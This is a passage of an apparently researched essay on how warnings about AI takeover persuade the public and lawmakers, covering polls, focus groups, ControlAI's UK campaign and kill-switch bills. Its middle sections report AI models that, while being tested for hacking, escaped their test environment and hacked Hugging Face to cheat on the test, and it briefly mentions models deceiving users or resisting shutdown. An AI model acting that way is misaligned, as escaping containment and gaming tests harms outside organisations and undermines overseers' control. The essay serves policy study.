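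Field also found that experts who knew less about AI safety were less worried. In his sample, 63% had little or no familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all find power useful. He concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the arguments. If so, explaining them should reduce it, but his experiment found no clear sign that it did. Causation could also run the other way, since researchers who find the subject silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary. But participants saw only a five-minute extract, which can't explain the arguments as well as a full account would, so neither explanation has been properly tested.

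Some of the written comments are more useful than the averages. Asked what was wrong with the reading, one expert replied, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Others objected to extrapolating trends. A more vivid story would probably make the first expert less receptive, because they wanted evidence.

### From belief to action

Many of these studies asked whether people wanted regulation or meant to read more, but none recorded whether anyone acted on those views or intentions. For example, Johanna's frightening and hopeful articles both made people somewhat more likely to say they would look for information or start a conversation within six months.

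Persuasion on other subjects can lead people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two randomised experiments in which people discussed a real petition with an AI model. In the first, the conversation made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign. In the second, it made them 19.7 points more likely to sign and 6.1 points more likely to give the money they had earned for charity to the group behind the petition. These effects are large compared with those of the written statements about automation that Battiston and colleagues tested, which did not increase even the intention to sign. A conversation can address a person's own doubts in a way that a page of text can't, and this may also have helped Soares at Harvard.

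The petitions were about matters such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament, so the result might not hold for AI takeover. Campaigners who warn that AI could manipulate people would also have to justify using chatbots to collect signatures. But volunteers could hold the conversations instead, and a campaign could measure how many people sign afterwards.

### How long does it last?

None of the researchers who tested warnings about AI risk report following up with participants weeks later. The Existential Risk Observatory found a 6.8-point rise in its first study and cites earlier research in which about half of such an effect persisted. At that rate, the rise would shrink to about 3.4 points. Battiston and colleagues, who did follow up after two months, found that their statements no longer affected demand for political intervention.

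A single burst of worry may therefore fade, but people hear about AI more than once. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked new groups of Americans to list three likely causes of human extinction before showing them anything. About 7% of participants mentioned AI in December 2022, and 12% did in April 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and months of news coverage. The most recent figure is 24%, from the observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The participants came from an online panel that isn't representative of the country, and the earliest figure includes Dutch people. Even so, years of news and conversation seem to have had a lasting effect that a single article may not.

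The size of the immediate effect is also uncertain. The three studies that asked people for a probability of disaster before and after a warning found average rises of about 6 or 7 percentage points at Harvard and in the observatory's first round, but about 1.3 points in the AI Impacts survey. The two studies with the larger rises had no control group, and one used an hour-long event while the other used professionally made news reports. The smaller figure is probably a better guide to the effect of a leaflet or a short post.

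Nobody has compared a story in which AI takes control and kills everyone with the same story in which people survive. Even Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines mainly tested whether existential warnings distract from present harms. Researchers could make the comparison without much difficulty by giving two groups the same account of how AI systems came to run the economy and the armed forces, changing only the ending, and showing a third group something unrelated. They could then ask separately about the chances of extinction and of permanently losing control, offer a real petition to sign, and repeat the questions a month later. Readers might find the version without deaths easier to believe, or they might be less concerned about a future in which they are still alive and comfortable.

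## Do real incidents persuade better than expert warnings?

Real incidents may persuade conservatives better than expert warnings, but the best evidence for this comes from focus groups and is only suggestive. In July 2026 Engagious told its groups that the heads of AI companies feared a catastrophe, and conservatives were not convinced. In August it told them about something an AI model had done, and catastrophe began to seem plausible to them. National polls show little sign that the same incident changed public opinion, perhaps because many people never heard about it.

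### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on the test and obtained information that raised their score. The breach was serious, but its immediate consequences were limited.

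OpenAI called its models' hack of Hugging Face an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* that the news sounded more like science fiction than a technical report. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, told Booth it was a wake-up call about loss of control. He asked what we should expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain one this capable. By the end of July, OpenAI had found that the incident affected more outside organisations than it first reported (ThaiCERT 2026, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*).

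### Two rounds of dial tests

Engagious held its first round on 28 and 29 July and its second on 13 and 20 August. NPR, its partner on a separate series of focus groups, describes it as a messaging firm in *5 takeaways from a year of listening to swing voters* (2026). Engagious doesn't say who commissioned the work, but any client probably favoured regulation, because Engagious calls its main script "pro-safety" and a rival script "opposition".

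By the second round, the main script made its points in this order:

1. Current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. Emerging problems: the Hugging Face incident.
3. Future problems: people causing a catastrophe with AI, people using AI to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Safeguards: six specific measures for the government to take, since the companies aren't taking safety seriously.

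Engagious planned from the start to open with familiar worries, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risk, and finish with regulation, but it hadn't expected to need a real example in the middle.

In the first round, the argument for taking catastrophe seriously was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In AI Impacts' earlier survey, an appeal to expert opinion ranked last of eleven arguments.

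For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident and why it was worrying. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says the future problems no longer seemed like fearmongering. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

OpenAI had disclosed the incident a week before the first round, but most people in the second round learned of it from Engagious, so the retelling probably mattered more than the earlier news coverage. Campaigners can't assume that an audience already knows about an incident, even a widely reported one.

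It is less clear what the participants came to believe, because Engagious reports reactions to catastrophic risk as a whole, not to each of the three future problems. Two of those problems involve people misusing AI, and only the last, AI threatening humans by itself, is close to takeover. Someone who had just heard about an AI system hacking a company might have become more afraid of criminals using the same tool.

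### Other explanations for the difference

Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it doesn't say how many took part. If each group had ten people, the second round could have gone better only because a few of its conservatives were more open to the subject. Engagious also gives no dial scores, so readers can't check the size of the effect.

The scripts differed in other ways too. In the second round, Engagious acknowledged that AI risk sounds like "science fiction" and "Hollywood", and participants responded by mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. A listener who is already thinking of *Terminator* may relax when the speaker raises the comparison first, so the admission alone could have made the warning more believable, or it could have worked only because a real incident came with it.

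Engagious also dropped the claim that AI is "making people dumber", which had done poorly because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. It used the claim that AI is dehumanising instead, which scored much better, especially with liberals. Participants in the second round may therefore have trusted the speaker more by the time they heard about catastrophe.

Engagious removed the company heads from its script when it added the Hugging Face incident. If conservatives disliked hearing from Musk, Altman or Amodei, they might have responded better to the new script even without the incident.

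A survey experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of four versions of a script, containing the warnings, the incident, both, or neither. All four would have the same opening and the same line about science fiction. The researchers would need about 400 people per version to have a good chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in the share who find catastrophe plausible. The version with both would be especially useful, because a warning from Amodei may sound more believable to someone who has just heard about an AI system that escaped.

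### Support for safeguards among people who don't fear catastrophe

Participants in the first round supported all six safeguards whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Under these safeguards, the Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, and AI companies would need to report worrying incidents and have a "kill switch" to turn AI off in a crisis. The government would also tighten export controls on AI chips, let states pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and give citizens more say over data centres.

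A much larger sample supports this finding. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans backed independent safety standards for AI companies, while 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. So at least 13% of Americans backed the standards without saying they were concerned.

This limits what the Hugging Face story could achieve. If people already supported the safeguards in July, a better argument for catastrophic risk could hardly win many more supporters in August. It might make existing supporters care more, or accept something stricter, such as a limit on training more powerful systems. Engagious doesn't report testing either effect.

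The kill switch is the most novel of the six safeguards for someone worried about takeover. It could stop a system that hadn't yet spread to other computers. It already has support from both parties in Congress, where Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the bill names the incident as an example.

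How a speaker describes the safeguards also matters. Conservatives accepted government regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals expected companies to break the rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that American rules would not constrain China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement, which any effective limit on AI training would need.

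The opposition script did badly. Participants doubted its promises about health, food and the economy, and didn't see AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But the script promoted AI's benefits, so the groups apparently never heard anyone argue that the Hugging Face incident was less alarming than it sounded.

### Did the incident change national opinion?

To see whether the incident changed national opinion, we would want a question that one pollster asked just before 21 July and again in August. By September, opinion could also have changed because of the warnings from Amodei and from the Anthropic researcher who resigned. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, mentions both as background to Politico's September poll, and YouGov introduced its British poll that month by referring to the week's warnings.

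The available comparisons mostly start too early or end too late.

| What people said | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Angry about AI (Rutgers) | 19%, late 2024 | 30%, August 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September 2026 |
| AI is moving too fast (Pew, then AP-NORC) | 63%, February 2026 | 64%, October 2026 |

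The first row, from Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), is the most useful because the second survey came after the incident but before the September warnings. Anger rose by 11 points, but the surveys were more than a year and a half apart, and people can be angry about AI for many reasons besides rogue models. About half the respondents also said they were worried.

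Public opinion of AI was already worsening before July. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% over the same period. In late June, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that concern was still rising among young adults. If the 11-point rise continued at the same pace, the share expecting more harm than good would grow by another five or six points between March and September, even without an incident.

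YouGov's figures for conservatives are harder to reconcile with the focus groups. If the Hugging Face story persuades conservatives, they should have been more worried in September 2026 than in 2023, but they weren't. Their concern may have fallen and then recovered, since concern among all Americans was lower in late 2024. A simpler explanation is that few of them had heard the story, or that they had heard it in a short news item that didn't explain why it mattered.

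An incident can be very persuasive and still barely affect a national poll. If a third of adults hear about it, and it raises the share of them who fear extinction by ten points, the national figure rises by only about three points. Two polls of 1,000 people each can easily differ by up to about four points by chance, so nobody could be confident the rise was real.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center has an unusually good baseline for measuring how the incident affected public opinion. It finished surveying 1,320 adults about AI on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure, and had asked many of the same questions in February and March. A repeat survey in August could have isolated the incident's effect fairly well, but one done now would also reflect the September warnings and later events.

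### Whom do people trust?

Company heads know a great deal about AI, but they also make money from it. Only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to a Bentley University and Gallup survey described by Semafor. Chief executives would find young adults especially hard to persuade. Gallup (2026) found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20% in a year, while the share with no trust rose from 29% to 41%.

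Distrust of companies may not explain why conservatives rejected the warnings, because Republicans are the political group that trusts businesses most on AI, even after their trust fell from 41% to 35%. Perhaps people who expect companies to behave responsibly see less reason to fear a catastrophe, whatever the companies' leaders say. Or conservatives may have objected to particular names. The script cited all three men, so we can't tell how conservatives would have responded to Musk alone, who campaigned for Donald Trump in 2024.

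An incident reduces the need for trust but doesn't remove it. Most people can't inspect OpenAI's records, so they still have to believe someone's account. Hugging Face had announced the attack five days before OpenAI took responsibility, and had gone to the police without knowing whose models were involved. A sceptic would have to explain why the victim and the company at fault agree. An admission of failure is also usually more believable than a prediction. However, the quarter of Americans who think AI leaders' warnings are marketing might suspect that OpenAI was advertising its models' abilities.

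Companies also have a lot of control over which incidents the public hears about. Booth reports that laws in California and New York require disclosure only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. OpenAI therefore didn't have to disclose this one. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company. Campaigners who rely on incidents would partly depend on disclosures from the companies they want to regulate.

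Officials may not be much better placed to deliver a warning. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that scepticism about government policy was widespread in June and that Republicans were divided. An employee who resigns in protest gives something up by speaking, and a security specialist at a hacked company can describe the attack first-hand. Either might do better than a chief executive, but Engagious didn't compare them.

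### How much does one incident prove?

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models were trying to get a higher score on a hacking test, and OpenAI had lowered their guardrails to run the test, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026). The models were not trying to take over the world. The incident arguably wasn't a loss of control in the official sense either, since OpenAI was able to step in, though some observers used the term.

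Specialists also disagree about what went wrong. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has audited safety in nuclear plants, told Booth that such test environments are "notoriously insecure" and that this one was never truly sealed off. She thinks the main lesson is that OpenAI needed stronger containment. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network agrees that containment should improve but thinks even best practice may not be enough for future systems. Three days after the disclosure, the public still didn't know how long the models had been running, whether they had worked together, or what instructions they had received.

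The incident supports one step in the argument for takeover risk, that access and resources help with almost any goal. The models broke into another company to get a high test score, a goal that seems harmless. The incident is much weaker evidence that an AI system would seek lasting power over people or could win a contest with humanity.

A speaker can make this limited claim and still include what horrified the focus groups. For example, they could say that models under test got out and hacked a real company to cheat, that the damage was limited, and that a stronger system with a more ambitious goal might be much harder to stop. Saying that AI has already tried to seize control would be a mistake, because an opponent could correct it in one sentence. Engagious' outline also uses the word "deception" to describe what the model did, and anyone who repeats it should be ready to explain whom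 the model deceived and how.

Even an accurate account might persuade less once listeners learn that OpenAI had lowered the guardrails. AI Impacts' arguments seemed to become less persuasive when objections accompanied them. Campaigners should therefore test the Hugging Face story with Khlaaf's objection and a reply to it before they rely on it.

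## What persuades lawmakers to act on takeover risk?

Lawmakers, unlike voters, can propose laws on AI. They are short of time and staff, hear from lobbyists constantly, and have to defend their positions in public. The best-documented attempt to persuade them is ControlAI's campaign in Britain, which won the public support of 125 politicians in 16 months by talking bluntly about extinction. The campaign has led to debates, an amendment and a bill, but not yet to a law. Nobody knows how much of this would have happened without the campaign.

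### From cold emails to signatures

ControlAI began briefing British politicians in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. The table shows the steps it hoped to take them through and how far it has got.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cold contact | Messages to lawmakers in all parties |
| Briefing | Over 150 parliamentarians by early 2026 |
| Signature | 125 by May 2026 |
| Public statement | Two House of Lords debates in January 2026 |
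| Parliamentary action | An amendment in March 2026 and a bill in September, neither of them law |

ControlAI asks lawmakers to sign a statement noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The statement adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and calls for the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. It doesn't mention takeover or loss of control, so the signatures are evidence of how lawmakers respond to warnings about extinction and superintelligence.

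García Martínez (2025), who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that about one in three of the first 70 or so lawmakers signed. By February 2026 she had given 140 first briefings, and ControlAI's chief executive, who posts as Andrea (2026), put the overall rate at about one in two. If a third of the first 70 signed and half of all 140 did, about two-thirds of the second 70 signed.

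The campaign's early supporters probably made later ones easier to win. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first ten were the hardest, since each risked looking foolish alone. Support then grew steadily with the number of briefings. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and more constituents were writing to their MPs.

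The one-in-two rate covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the emails. In the most detailed assessment of the campaign, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author give the rate as 48.5% and count more than 160 meetings, which would account for roughly 80 signatures. The other 45 or so supporters must have signed without a briefing, including an estimated five to ten won over by constituents' emails alone. By the same assessment, the 125 signatories are about 9% of all UK parliamentarians, which is a better guide to what a campaign can expect if it writes to everyone.

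ControlAI has since used its method abroad. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries, as well as more than 90 congressional offices in Washington. In Canada, a single employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and Parliament held hearings on superintelligence. The method therefore probably works outside Westminster too.

### What worked in the meetings

García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the politicians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems.

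García Martínez found it was a mistake to open by telling lawmakers that AI could cause extinction, because they would ask how, and she lacked the authority to convince them on her own. Instead she showed them the Center for AI Safety's statement and let them read who had signed it. Appeals to expert opinion did badly in AI Impacts' survey of the public and with Engagious' conservative focus groups. They may work better on politicians, who have to justify their decisions later, because an MP who has to explain a signature can point to Geoffrey Hinton. Some politicians suspected that company heads were exaggerating the risk to attract investment. García Martínez answered that independent scientists had signed too, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

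She could quote Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who said in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". She also brought newspaper articles, which politicians often asked to keep, and a YouGov poll in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them.

Arguments had to be simple enough for politicians to repeat to others. One argument that worked was that AI is "grown, not built", because engineers train a system on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Many politicians were surprised to learn that a model can deceive its users or resist being shut down without anyone having programmed it to. Another argument that worked compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to show that their products are safe before they go into use.

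The objections she describes were often unstated assumptions. One parliamentarian thought a company's board would stop any dangerous project, so she asked whether boards always prevent harm. Others thought an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against people, though it would only need to work out that deception served its goal. Some were defeatist, pointing out that governments couldn't even get videos of suicides off the internet. She replied that this was a reason to act before companies release a dangerous technology.

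She found that approaching only politicians with a known interest in AI was slow, and that technical terms confused people. One parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", and she now brings up specific next steps much earlier. She also found that politicians' backgrounds, such as whether they had studied computing or worked on environmental problems, mattered more than their party, though she had expected Labour and Conservative politicians to need different arguments.

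García Martínez also learned not to take politeness as agreement, because parliamentarians rarely tell a visitor that an idea is stupid. She judges a meeting by whether the politician signs, introduces a colleague or offers to host an event. Her experience is a good reason to be cautious about the private praise that Soares's book received in Congress.

In other respects her experience supports Soares, who says that officials respond well to frankness. When ControlAI first showed its statement to staffers and MPs, they said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but politicians did sign it. ControlAI didn't offer a milder statement to a similar group, so we can't tell whether one would have won more signatures or more powerful signatories. Its staff also take care to explain how AI works before they mention systems escaping human control.

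Segerie has had a harder time with ministers' advisers in Europe. He writes in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed governments in 2026, it helped him to talk about cyberattacks, but the advisers "stopped there" and some asked whether it was just hype. He thinks the best evidence to show policymakers comes from studies in which models behaved dangerously in tests, and he uses one in all his presentations. He also thinks it can make sense to be less blunt in a first meeting if the official might accept a useful measure without believing in catastrophe.

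### How much is a signature worth?

lgonza and the co-author call ControlAI's campaign one of the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics, and recommend giving it more money. They are not independent. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some of its staff founded, and ControlAI could comment on their draft. They disclose all this and invite criticism.

ControlAI's campaign has been compared with eight others, including Zero Hour, which asks politicians to back a climate and nature bill. Zero Hour won 246 supporters in about five and a half years, or 45 a year, while ControlAI won 125 in 16 months, or 94 a year. But ControlAI's total includes 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and about half of the other 93 are peers. If we count only MPs, who sit in the elected House of Commons, both campaigns gained about 35 a year. The People's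 Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, gained 87 MPs in one year.

ControlAI's pace was less exceptional than it looks from the headline figure, but it still did well given that it had only about three people working to persuade British politicians, few of whom had heard of its subject. Zero Hour started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, and the referendum campaign had well-connected leaders and a sympathetic press.

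Politicians also risk less by signing than it might seem. The assessment rates ControlAI's request as "high" in commitment, but a signatory can read the first sentence as a report of what experts have said, and the last is only a request that the government keep a promise. The signatories include peers, who never face voters, and members of the devolved legislatures, who don't vote on laws at Westminster. About 46 MPs signed, roughly 7% of the Commons, and they could do so without voting against their party.

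Later requests were harder to agree to. Only 11 MPs sponsored the amendment of March 2026. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support a ban on superintelligence that his government had already declined to back. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The letter is better evidence of conviction than the original signatures, although incidents involving rogue AI agents the preceding summer may have persuaded some of those who signed it.

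It is hard to say what would have happened without ControlAI. García Martínez herself credits two outside causes: sexual deepfakes, which led some politicians to doubt existing laws, and the visible speed of AI progress. But she often met politicians who had never heard of the risk, and many signed soon afterwards. It is unlikely that most of them would have found and signed the statement on their own. Parliament, though, probably would have taken up the subject by late 2026 anyway, at least to some extent, because of the incidents that summer.

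ControlAI has also mostly talked to people who don't run the government. lgonza and the co-author found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. Backbenchers can start a debate or embarrass a minister, but ministers decide which bills get enough parliamentary time to pass.

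### From signatures to bills

The first results were speeches. On 8 January 2026, a peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK, and seek an international ban. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) shows that the peer also recommended *Ex Machina*, a film about an AI that resists being shut down. When the subject came up again on 3 February, Lord Leong replied for the government by listing the international bodies it was working with and spoke of standards and transparency, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026). His reply was slightly blander than a written answer from November 2025, in which Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously".

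On 18 March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and ten others tabled NC12, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules that protect essential services from hackers. Sobel drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened large-scale loss of life, critical infrastructure or national security. The minister would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the power would apply to data centres in the UK, so it would be little use against a system running abroad.

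The Commons finished its main debates on the bill on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that MPs voted on three amendments that day and rejected one on reducing reliance on foreign technology by 255 votes to 77. NC12 does not seem to have got into the bill, since *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that peers were still asking in September for an emergency "kill switch".

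On 8 September, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had written. It would ban the development of superintelligence in the UK, create criminal offences with possible prison sentences, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. In his speech, quoted in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* by the law firm Pinsent Masons, Sobel described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" that could seize control of infrastructure. He presented this takeover risk as a threat to national sovereignty, telling MPs that "we need to take back control".

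The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November, but the bill probably won't become law. Backbenchers' bills rarely pass without government support, and the government said this one was not the right approach. According to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), though, ministers were considering narrower measures on national security.

In October, the minister for AI told Parliament that Britain must prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents "act beyond their instructions" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He promised a specialist team to respond to them and said he would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could help. A week later, the government tabled an amendment to the bill that would help it find out how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance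 protections against AI cyber threats*). In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) criticises a new government clause as too broad because it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make developers test their models, and punish those that refused. MPs were still voting on the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November (Ayes and Noes, 2026, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*).

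The government therefore used the bill that NC12 had tried to amend, for a related purpose. ControlAI may have helped by getting MPs to see a cybersecurity bill as a way to deal with rogue AI. But Narayan's statement refers to agents that were already acting on their own. The government had just watched them break into companies, so it had good reason to act even without a campaign.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached similar conclusions with a less alarming argument. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's protections, including mandatory incident reporting, controls on training and containment, and a "power to stop". The committee mainly argues that people and businesses won't adopt AI unless they trust it, and that escapes from test environments have damaged that trust. Politicians who find talk of extinction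 embarrassing could easily support that argument.

The next day, the Welsh MP Ben Lake was due to open the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). Lake called the danger "runaway machine intelligence".

### How takeover enters the law

As ControlAI's campaign moved towards legislation, its language shifted from extinction to loss of human control. The 2024 statement mentions extinction. NC12 describes systems that can "escape human oversight". The bill defines superintelligence partly by its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". An AI system that took over the country without killing anyone would fit this definition. Lawyers have a practical reason to prefer such language, because a court can't punish anyone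 after extinction, but it can ask whether a company was building a system able to overpower the authorities.

Elsewhere, lawmakers have mostly used the term "loss of control". Stix and colleagues found that the definitions differ a good deal.

| Text | What it covers | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Developers assess and reduce the risk | Adopted in 2025 |
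| California's SB 53 | Loss of control as one kind of "critical safety incident" | Developers identify, respond to and report incidents | Law |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | A long list, from disobeying instructions to resisting shutdown | The Department of Energy evaluates how likely it is | Bill |
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | AI able to displace or subvert human authorities | Bans development | Bill |

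If an AI agent copied itself onto outside computers and engineers found and deleted it a day later, the incident would count as loss of control under Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's American bill, because the agent went beyond what its designers intended. It would probably count under the EU code too, since Stix and colleagues point out that the code doesn't require the loss to be irreversible. It wouldn't count under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because the engineers regained control fairly easily. In California, the company might not have to disclose the incident, since Booth reports that the state's disclosure rule has a high threshold of deaths, injuries or damage.

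The American definition is so broad that a shop's chatbot could meet it by offering a refund against instructions. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will lead to false alarms and make officials sceptical of the whole subject. A narrow definition, however, misses early warnings. For takeover, a broad reporting rule with a separate, stricter category for systems that resist control would probably be more useful than a single definition.

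These differences also affect what a campaigner can conclude from a vote. A senator who supports a law on "loss of control" may be thinking of misbehaving chatbots. Senator Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, which he unveiled with Representative Greg Casar on 23 September, is hard to misread. It would also pause the development of advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). But Pinsent Masons expected the bill to make little progress against a Republican majority and a president who favours rapid development.

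### Stages of persuasion and the case for repetition

Segerie describes four levels of persuasion among policymakers. At Level 0, they know that serious people think there is a big problem. At Level 1 they are convinced themselves, at Level 2 they push for safety, and at Level 3 they keep pushing even when they have to sacrifice something or end up isolated. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums haven't reached Level 0. He thinks most of the members of Congress who have discussed the subject are at Level 0 or 1.

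Segerie accepted a finer scale suggested by a commenter on his post. It separates people who are concerned in private from those who have said so on the record, and adds a top level for politicians who persuade their colleagues. Separating private from public concern is useful because one politician may be convinced but stay silent, while another may sign ControlAI's statement as a favour to a colleague without being convinced. Sobel is near the top of either scale, since he is promoting a ban that his own party's government opposes.

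Segerie argues that a single conversation will rarely move anyone up a level. He cites research by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla on deep canvassing, in which a canvasser has a long, non-judgemental conversation with a voter at the door. Ten minutes of this changed attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd. If the most effective method known does so little, he writes, we should expect "almost nothing" from half an hour with a minister's busy chief of staff.

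The figure matches experiments that Kalla and Broockman published in 2020, but those experiments are less directly relevant to lawmakers than Segerie implies. They dealt with prejudice against groups such as immigrants, about whom many voters already had firm views, whereas most politicians in ControlAI's meetings had no settled opinion about superintelligence. The effect was small but lasted at least four months. In one experiment, conversations that used only arguments had no effect, while those in which people also exchanged personal stories did. If that carries over to politicians, how briefings are conducted could matter as much as how many are held.

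About half the politicians ControlAI briefed went on to sign, which also looks inconsistent with "almost nothing", but the two findings measure different things. A politician who is already close to signing may need only a small change in belief, or none if a respected colleague has signed. Persuading someone who has signed to support an unpopular amendment is harder, and one briefing is less likely to be enough.

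Segerie's better argument for repetition is that people take a problem more seriously when they hear about it from independent sources. He says he often ignores a problem until a second person raises it separately. Officials have more reason to believe a warning about takeover if they hear it from a scientist, a journalist and a constituent than if they hear it three times from one lobbyist. He therefore wants funders to stop rejecting projects on the grounds that another group already covers the same institution. In his experience, "covered" can mean that one person gave one talk there in 2023. But ten groups with the same funder don't count as independent sources.

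There appears to be no randomised study of how legislators respond to different descriptions of takeover or extinction risk. Segerie writes that almost nobody systematically studies what convinces policymakers, such as what would move an adviser from worrying about cyberattacks to worrying about loss of control. The closest experiment is probably by Schiff and Schiff (2023), who emailed US state legislators about AI policy in general and found that stories attracted about as much interest as expert information.

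ControlAI could run a better test without much extra work, because it can't brief everyone at once. In a country where it is just starting, it could choose at random which lawmakers to approach in the first six months and compare their speeches, signatures and votes with those of the rest. It could also open half of its briefings with extinction and the other half with loss of control. With 200 lawmakers in each half, it could reliably detect a difference in signing rates of about 14 percentage points. Lawmakers talk to each other, which would blur the comparison, but the results would still be much better evidence than campaigners have now.

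## Do warnings about takeover have unwanted effects?

Warnings about AI takeover can win over lawmakers and still do harm elsewhere. Critics say they draw attention away from the damage AI already does, turn AI into a partisan issue, damage campaigners' credibility when no disaster follows, and help the companies that campaigners want to restrain. Experiments suggest that people who read about existential risk still worry about present harms. There is much less evidence about how the warnings affect institutions, political parties and the AI industry, where any harm could take years to appear.

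### Do people stop worrying about present harms?

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of AI catastrophe makes people neglect present harms. In June 2023, weeks after the extinction statement, an editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how the public debates risk, asks in reply why people shouldn't care about both.

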